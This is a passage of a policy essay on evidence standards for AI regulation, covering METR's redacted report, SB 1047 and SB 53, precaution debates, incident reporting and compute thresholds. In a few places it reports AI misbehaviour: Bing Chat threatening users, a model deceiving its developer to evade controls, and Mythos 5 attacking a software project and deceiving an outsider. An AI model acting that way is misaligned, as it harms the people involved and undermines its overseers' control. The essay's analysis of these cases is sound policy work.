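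The public version is least useful for predicting future progress, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. A government therefore can't judge from it whether the faster pace will last.

Outsiders can still reason from the headline figure, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but saw only the public report. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply three times as much as before to double the total:

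0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

Cotra allows for new methods being produced two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. The output of new methods then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour.

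Cotra's figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak confirmation. The staff figure came from a chat poll, and Cotra's depends on assumptions that outsiders can't check. If experiments mattered more than labour, the same doubling would imply a much larger figure.

Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its share prospectus, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so outsiders can't fully check the company's assessment.

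A legislature can ask for evidence that the public doesn't get. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company declined, saying that public disclosure could help other developers go faster. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argues that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential. This is a good argument, though every extra reader makes a leak a little more likely.

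### When a government hears first

In one case, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government much more than they told the public. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) says the two companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publicly name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

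The public first heard about it from the government, whose message was confusing. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA described the discoveries in a separate notice as "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

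The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. A bank could act on this by switching earlier than planned, even without knowing how the attacks work. But it could not tell which of its systems to replace first, because that depends on which algorithms are weak.

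Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

Outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES attack was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

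For some attacks, a company can prove its discovery without revealing the method. If it says it can forge signatures, a sceptic can choose a message and ask the company to forge a signature on it. A modest speed-up can't be demonstrated this way, so someone has to see the work. In the December case, the two companies restricted access to their findings, so most outsiders have to trust the findings without checking them.

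The case for secrecy is strong here because attackers could use the methods before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems. It will weaken as they replace them, so a government could agree on a date for publishing the methods. The case for the METR redactions is less clear. Publishing information that helps competitors may speed up the whole industry, which would worry a safety regulator, but it would also take away Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction, and neither concern has an obvious end date.

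Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The FDA discovered that heat was distorting the ranitidine results because it could see how the laboratory had done the test. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, the nearest substitute for publication is a second team that has the same access and reports separately. A government could pay for this team and choose its members, so that the company would not select both teams.

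### What government institutes can obtain

Governments already have technical bodies that could do some of this work. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements allowed the institute to assess the capabilities and risks of the companies' models. The agreements also provided for access to major new models before and after release.

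Britain's AI Security Institute also gets more access than a customer does. In July it ran cyber tests with the developers' misuse filters off, and it published the result even though this was embarrassing for both Anthropic and the institute.

However, access to models would not have answered METR's question, which required training records and interviews. An institute that wants to follow the pace of research needs an agreement covering documents and staff. It also needs to settle in advance who controls redactions, whether it can tell ministers what the public may not see, and whether it must report that a company refused a request. Without these terms, a company that dislikes one report can provide less for the next.

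### What companies tell regulators

Governments also receive evidence without asking for access. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Critics worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material that only the companies can easily produce.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 dockets from ten agencies. Dockets are the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They started with 13,698 comments and removed mass mailings, duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. On a hand-labelled set, about four in five of the model's extractions were correct, and it found between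 81% and 90% of the citations.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than private individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association about seven, and a university or civil society group nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did.

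Preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the others may have been too recent to have been through peer review. An agency that ignored preprints would lose much of the research it receives, so agencies need staff who can judge unreviewed work.

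More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' data, 40.3% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts their statement that business commenters most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

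These results count against a simple version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with studies, but they don't rule out capture by other routes. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, so companies that write longer or more frequent comments could still supply a lot of material. They also excluded reports attached to comments and did not know what the cited websites contained, which may have included companies' own technical reports. Lobbying and private meetings leave no citations. A company can also influence a rule by leaving out what it knows, as the two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest.

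Companies can also influence research before anyone cites it. Tran and colleagues review earlier work describing how AI firms fund academic research, sponsor academic events and control much of the data and computing power that researchers need. That work compares these practices to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. This is evidence that companies have the means to shape research, but showing that they changed its conclusions would require comparing funded studies with similar independent ones.

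Tran and colleagues' method can't detect this kind of influence. If a professor cites a study that an AI company paid for, the method counts it as research supplied by a university. So industry could cite very little itself and still have shaped much of what regulators read. An agency could find out how common this is by asking commenters who funded the studies they cite and who supplied the models, data and computing power.

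## Deciding how much evidence a measure needs

After a government has gathered all the evidence it can, it still has to decide whether that evidence is strong enough to act on. California faced this decision in 2024 over a bill meant to prevent disasters of a kind that AI had never caused.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and criminal conduct by a largely unsupervised model also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

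Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

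Most of these were duties to test, document and report, but one provision barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

In 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She pointed out that there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Opponents of the bill called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

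Lofgren's second objection is harder to answer. The bill made developers liable for critical harms, but they had no standardised test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause one. Someone convinced that a danger is real can still doubt that a law will reduce it if nobody knows how to comply.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that developers had themselves identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. The largest companies had also promised to do the tests that the bill required. He argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate.

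Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

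Casper and colleagues say Newsom opposed the bill because nobody had observed the risks it addressed. That description fits Lofgren's letter much better than Newsom's veto message, since his main objection would apply even if the risks were well documented. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

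### Asking for strong evidence first

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a short statement of principle, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because a major law written without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

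This is a narrower claim than "no evidence, no regulation". Bommasani and colleagues think transparency requirements would help researchers analyse the risks, and suggest a registry of capable models might too. They also want researchers and officials to agree on a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on what to do if it appears. But the statement doesn't define "highly committal", so opponents of almost any law can quote it.

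The same 17 researchers and three others gave more specific advice in July 2025. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction. By then they held that weak evidence is a reason to collect more, and that governments can use the law to do so.

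Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for a stricter condition in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He says governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems. Laws on fraud and hacking already apply to people who use AI. He also cites false alarms such as the one over GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that many people thought was too dangerous to release. By 2024, he writes, far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

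Casado has a financial interest in the outcome. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he told a conference, according to Fortune (2024). His argument can still be right, and comparing AI with existing tools is sensible because it stops a government from blaming a chatbot for information that anyone can find in a library. SB 1047 contained a version of this test, since it excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

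However, Casado uses "marginal risk" in an unusual sense, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Bommasani and colleagues use it in the ordinary sense, to mean the additional risk that AI creates. British officials described the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 as more frequent but not new in kind, so AI may have added a good deal of marginal risk under the ordinary definition but none under Casado's.

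The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by one percentage point over the previous model. No single release looks important, but ten releases add ten points. A government that uses marginal risk should therefore compare every model with the same fixed set of tools.

### Acting on risks that have no track record

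Some risks have no past cases to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. Without past cases or a reliable model, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement.

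Such judgements about human extinction vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about rare dangers either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates every danger with a probability below 1%, yet with a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better.

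They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. A state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that the burden should be heavier when a rule restricts companies that build tools rather than the criminals who misuse them, or when a government bypasses normal lawmaking.

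This is a strong argument against treating "3%" as a measurement. It is weaker against SB 1047, which covered damage of $500 million or more. Kapoor and Narayanan note that computer worms have caused billions of dollars of damage, so at least some of the harms in the bill can be estimated from past cases. The argument also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since nobody has a track record of predicting that.

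Defenders of precaution draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration on the environment, which governments adopted in 1992. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* applies the principle to AI, arguing that when the stakes are high and the matter is urgent, policymakers can't wait for the science to mature.

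For catastrophic risks, another reason not to wait is that the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Transformer makes this point about SB 1047 and proposes that governments and companies agree in advance which capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle would forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, including regulation, because a rule can also cause serious harm. A ban on a model that finds software flaws, for example, might leave hospitals easier to attack. The Rio version avoids this objection by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but it leaves open how a government should judge cost-effectiveness when it doesn't know the size of the risk.

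### Why the evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. Their objection is to setting the standard so high that governments never act, and it rests partly on a claim that the existing evidence is skewed. They describe six sources of bias:

- **Selective disclosure.** In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from it.
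- **Ease of measurement.** It is fairly easy to check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, and much harder to detect subtle associations that affect how it describes people.
- **Lack of precedent.** A system can work well for years before it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.
- **Who does the research.** AI researchers come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India.
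- **What researchers value.** Their evidence here is the Birhane study, in which influential papers mostly valued performance.
- **Industry involvement.** Companies that regulation would affect fund and publish much of the research.

The first and last of these are the best supported. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of academics working on AI had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. The study shows how common these ties are, but not how often they changed a result.

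Challenger is a less convincing example. Its nine earlier successful flights were too few to be good evidence of safety, and engineers had warned that the seals on the booster rockets might fail in cold weather. The managers who approved the launch had evidence of danger and did not act on it, which is a different problem from having none.

Casper and colleagues also concentrate on biases that would make AI look safer than it is. Other biases can make it look more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting it. Journals and the press also tend to favor reports of striking failures over uneventful tests. An official who accepts that the evidence is biased therefore can't assume that the true risk is higher than it looks, and has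 to ask which bias affects the particular study.

### Tobacco, climate and AI

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of industries that wanted to delay regulation. They print three similar statements without saying who made them. One is from a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", one is from the physicist Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and one is from Lofgren and other members of Congress, writing about AI in 2024. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

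But similar words don't show that the situations were similar. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor's testimony, that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence. For the gravest AI risks, the evidence is limited, and even researchers who take loss of control seriously have graded it as only weakly plausible. Someone who calls the evidence limited in 2026 may just be describing the research accurately.

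Another difference is that tobacco companies denied their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs might be. Hiscott acknowledges this limit to the comparison but offers the cynical explanation that stressing the danger may help AI companies persuade regulators to rely on their expertise.

Some past warnings were exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The choice of examples can make sceptics look like lobbyists, as with tobacco and climate change, or make warnings look like panic, as with encryption. Measuring how often early warnings prove right would require collecting warnings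 about many technologies without knowing beforehand how each one turned out.

Conflicts of interest are a fair concern. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and several company founders. The statement should have disclosed these ties. The group did list many such ties in its 2025 article, and its call there for more disclosure from companies suggests that it was not trying to protect them.

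The comparison between AI developers and tobacco and oil companies is strongest on access to information. Tobacco and oil companies did not tell the public everything they knew about the dangers of their products, and AI developers also hold evidence that outsiders can't see. This supports making developers disclose more, but it doesn't show that any particular limit on their products would be justified.

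### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner because these produce the missing evidence.

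They list 15 goals. The first is a government institute that studies the risks. Most of the others would require developers to register their most capable models, assess and document the risks, allow independent assessments, monitor how the models are used, and report serious incidents. The list also includes protecting whistleblowers and labeling AI-generated content. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals, and Britain and the United States only one each, although several laws have been passed since.

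Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. A developer that follows this advice has an incentive not to investigate dangers at all. If the law requires every developer to keep such records, and courts can compare them, a careless developer faces more legal risk from keeping sparse records than from recording dangers honestly.

The proposal also answers part of Newsom's objection to thresholds based on size. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger. However, including a harmless model creates only some unnecessary paperwork if the threshold decides who has to register, whereas it could mean losing a useful product if the threshold decides who may release a model. A registry based on size would still miss the small but dangerous models that Newsom raised.

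Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a company spending $100 million on a single model. They give no figures for more demanding process rules, such as independent risk assessments. They point out that the largest developers have already promised to do risk assessments, but a smaller developer may have no team for this, and the cost of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to the company's size.

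Process rules are also supposed to impose little burden because they only require documents, but they are supposed to work because those documents expose developers to lawsuits and public pressure. If that exposure changes behaviour, the rules have effects beyond paperwork. For example, a developer might delay a useful model because its documentation would look bad in court. The delay may be a good outcome, but its downsides should be counted when assessing the rules.

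The boundary between the two kinds of rule can also be unclear. SB 1047 had a process rule requiring developers to test their models and a substantive rule prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The tests would have supplied the evidence for enforcing the prohibition. Opponents who call this a slippery slope are right that the rules are connected. Casper and colleagues reply that if new evidence persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

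Poor tests are a more serious problem. If the law requires an assessment but the available methods are weak, developers will produce reports that look reassuring but show little. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for the raw results and methods, as SB 1047 did, instead of a statement that the model is safe.

The two sides are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues support several of these rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as policies that would help however AI develops. Of the critics discussed here, only Casado would apparently oppose new duties of this kind, since he wants to keep to existing rules until the marginal risks are understood. But developers hold much of the evidence needed to understand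 those risks, so his condition may be hard to meet without some duty to disclose it. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, as narrower and focused on transparency.

### The cost of each mistake

Philosophers of science have a general explanation for why a reporting duty should need less evidence than a ban. In 1953, Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

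In 2000, Heather Douglas showed why scientists can't fully solve the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the borderline cases as cancer raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. Someone has to make that trade-off before there is any probability to report.

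AI testers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether an ambiguous action counts as cheating or deception. They should say how they treated borderline cases, so that an official with different priorities can ask for a second count that treats those cases differently.

A government can err by adopting a measure that turns out to be unnecessary or by failing to adopt one that was needed. An unnecessary registration duty does little harm, but an unnecessary ban on releasing a model may do a lot, so a ban should need stronger evidence unless the harm it prevents is much larger still. A single standard of proof for all AI policy would therefore be too strict for some measures and too lax for others.

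### A worked example

Suppose that a measure costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. Without the measure, the chance of the loss is either 1% or 9% a year, and the government considers the two equally likely. A study will reveal the true figure after one year, and the government cares about the total cost over two years.

In any one year, the measure is worth having if the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

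chance of loss × ½ × 100 > 2

This is true whenever the chance is above 4%, so the government should use the measure if it knows the chance is 9% and not use it if it knows the chance is 1%.

In the first year it doesn't know, so it has to use the average, 5%. The expected cost is 4.5 with the measure (2 for the measure plus 2.5 for the remaining risk) and 5 without it.

The study's results are available by the second year. If the chance is 9%, the government uses the measure, at an expected cost of 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. If the chance is 1%, it does not use the measure, and the expected cost is 1. The average of the two is 3.75. If the government must keep the measure whatever the results, the expected cost in the second year is 4.5, the same as in the first.

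The last column of the table differs only in assuming that nobody can repair a loss from the first year, so that loss adds another 100 in the second.

| Decision | Expected cost if losses can be repaired | Expected cost if a first-year loss is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, and drop the measure if the study finds a 1% chance | 4.5 + 3.75 = 8.25 | 7 + 3.75 = 10.75 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 | 10 + 3.75 = 13.75 |
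| Act now with a measure that cannot be dropped | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 |
| Never act | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

If losses can be repaired, acting early is the best choice only if the government can reverse the measure later. A permanent measure is worse than waiting, because half the time the government will be left with a measure it doesn't need. This supports Bommasani and colleagues' caution about highly committal policy, if "committal" means hard to reverse.

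If the loss is irreversible, acting now with a permanent measure becomes better than waiting. Acting costs 11.5 and waiting costs 13.75, because a year without protection is much more dangerous. The loss doesn't have to last very long for this to happen. Even a permanent measure is better than waiting once a first-year loss costs more than 110 in total.

The same sums show how likely the 9% figure must be for acting now to be better than waiting, and a government can use that probability as its standard of proof. If losses can be repaired, the standard is 37.5% for a measure the government can drop and about 55% for one it can't. If a first-year loss is irreversible, the standards fall to 12.5% and about 26%. The standard therefore varies more than fourfold across the four cases, even though the evidence is the same.

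Narayanan and Kapoor would object that for AI every number here is a guess. They also doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the benefits lost through restrictions, or even tell whether some restrictions reduce the danger. For these reasons, 8.25 shouldn't be presented as a finding. But a government that waits is also guessing that the risk is too low to justify acting, and the calculation shows how low it would have to be. If officials know roughly what a measure's downsides are and what it would prevent, they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If they can't judge even that, they should prefer measures that have small downsides and are easy to drop.

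The example also shows how much evidence is worth. Without the study, the government's best option is to act in both years, at a cost of 9. The study lowers this to 8.25, so it is worth up to 0.75, more than a third of the measure's annual cost. If the study is possible only when developers have to hand over their test results, a reporting duty is worth adopting as long as it costs less than 0.75. This puts numbers on the argument of Casper and colleagues, which depends on process rules being cheap.

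The study's value also depends on its accuracy. If the study gave the wrong answer one time in five, its value would fall from 0.75 to 0.35. If it were wrong more than three times in eight, it would be worth nothing, because the government should then keep the measure whatever the study found.

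## Choosing measures that the evidence can support

Even a rule with small downsides is useless if nobody can tell whether companies are following it. Before adopting a rule, a government should know what it must measure to enforce it, whether anyone can measure that now, and what evidence would show that the rule is failing. A duty to publish a document is easy to enforce, but a ban on unsafe models is much harder because it depends on a safety test that nobody has.

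### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Much of this went into SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic.)

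SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework. Checking whether the company follows it takes internal records, and even those won't help if the framework makes only vague promises, such as to "test thoroughly". If the law is failing, the frameworks will probably get less specific with each revision, which outsiders can track by comparing versions. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

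Incident reporting is harder to enforce. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must report such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

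SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. California's definition would probably not have covered Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July, because the model deceived an outsider and AISI found no real-world harm. The incident is still some of the best available evidence about how such models misbehave.

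The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. A regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked. It could estimate what it is missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 15, and 5 are on both lists. The companies caught 5 of the researchers' 15, or a third, so if the two lists are independent, the true total is about

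20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate of 60 is probably too low. It is rough but better than treating 20 as the total, and it costs little if someone funds the second list.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits.

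An auditor with access to records can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release, and whether staff reported the incidents they knew about. Judging whether the tests were good enough to find a danger is much harder, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. A clean audit is evidence that a company followed its procedures but only weak evidence that its models are safe. A government should worry if every audit is clean, or if an incident occurs in an area that an auditor has just approved.

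### Thresholds based on computing power

All these laws have to define which developers they cover, and most do so partly by the amount of computation used in training. Legislators like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it goes up with cost, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It is also easy to calculate. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

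6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Both numbers date from late 2023. Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold covered the best models of the time and few others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was aimed at the next generation, so it used 10²⁶, which no known model had reached. California used the same figure in SB 1047 and then in SB 53. Reaching it takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months. A regulator can check the figure a developer reports against the developer's chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use, so training compute is one of the few quantities in AI policy that governments can measure now.

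The amount of computation used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods were halving the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that has continued, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 needs about 4 × 10²⁴ now, which is below even the EU's threshold. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but even 14 months implies a more than sixfold fall.

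Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more computation when it answers. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks to this extra computation. A threshold based on training doesn't count it, and some of it happens after the model has left the developer's control. Xavier (2026) therefore says in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

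DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, is one example of this. In January 2025, it rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. By the same formula, the main training run of its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

A threshold like this is failing if ordinary benchmarks show that models below it are as capable as models above it. Lawmakers can limit the damage by making the number easy to change and allowing exceptions. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027. The 2025 California report favoured combining computing power with other criteria, which seems right because regulators can use computing power to decide whom to ask for information, but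 not to show that a model is dangerous.

Revenue is a common second criterion, but it would not cover a well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model and gave it away before earning $500 million.

### Duties to use "state of the art" tests

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to test models by state-of-the-art methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail that the Act leaves out. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

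Signatories have to define levels of risk by what a model can do, decide which levels they will accept, and test their models against those levels. They usually also have to bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

To prove that a developer's tests fell short, the Commission has to show that a better method existed and that the developer could have used it. This is possible for basic practices, since few experts would defend reporting a single run without error bars or testing for misuse only with the safeguards on. For anything more advanced, the Commission would need experts to agree on which method is better, but when safety researchers compared research proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, they initially agreed on which was better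 only slightly more often than chance.

A "state of the art" duty has the advantage of becoming stricter as research improves, without a new law. But a developer can comply fully and still learn little about a risk for which nobody has a good test. Developers also do much of the research on testing, so they have a lot of influence over the standard that applies to them.

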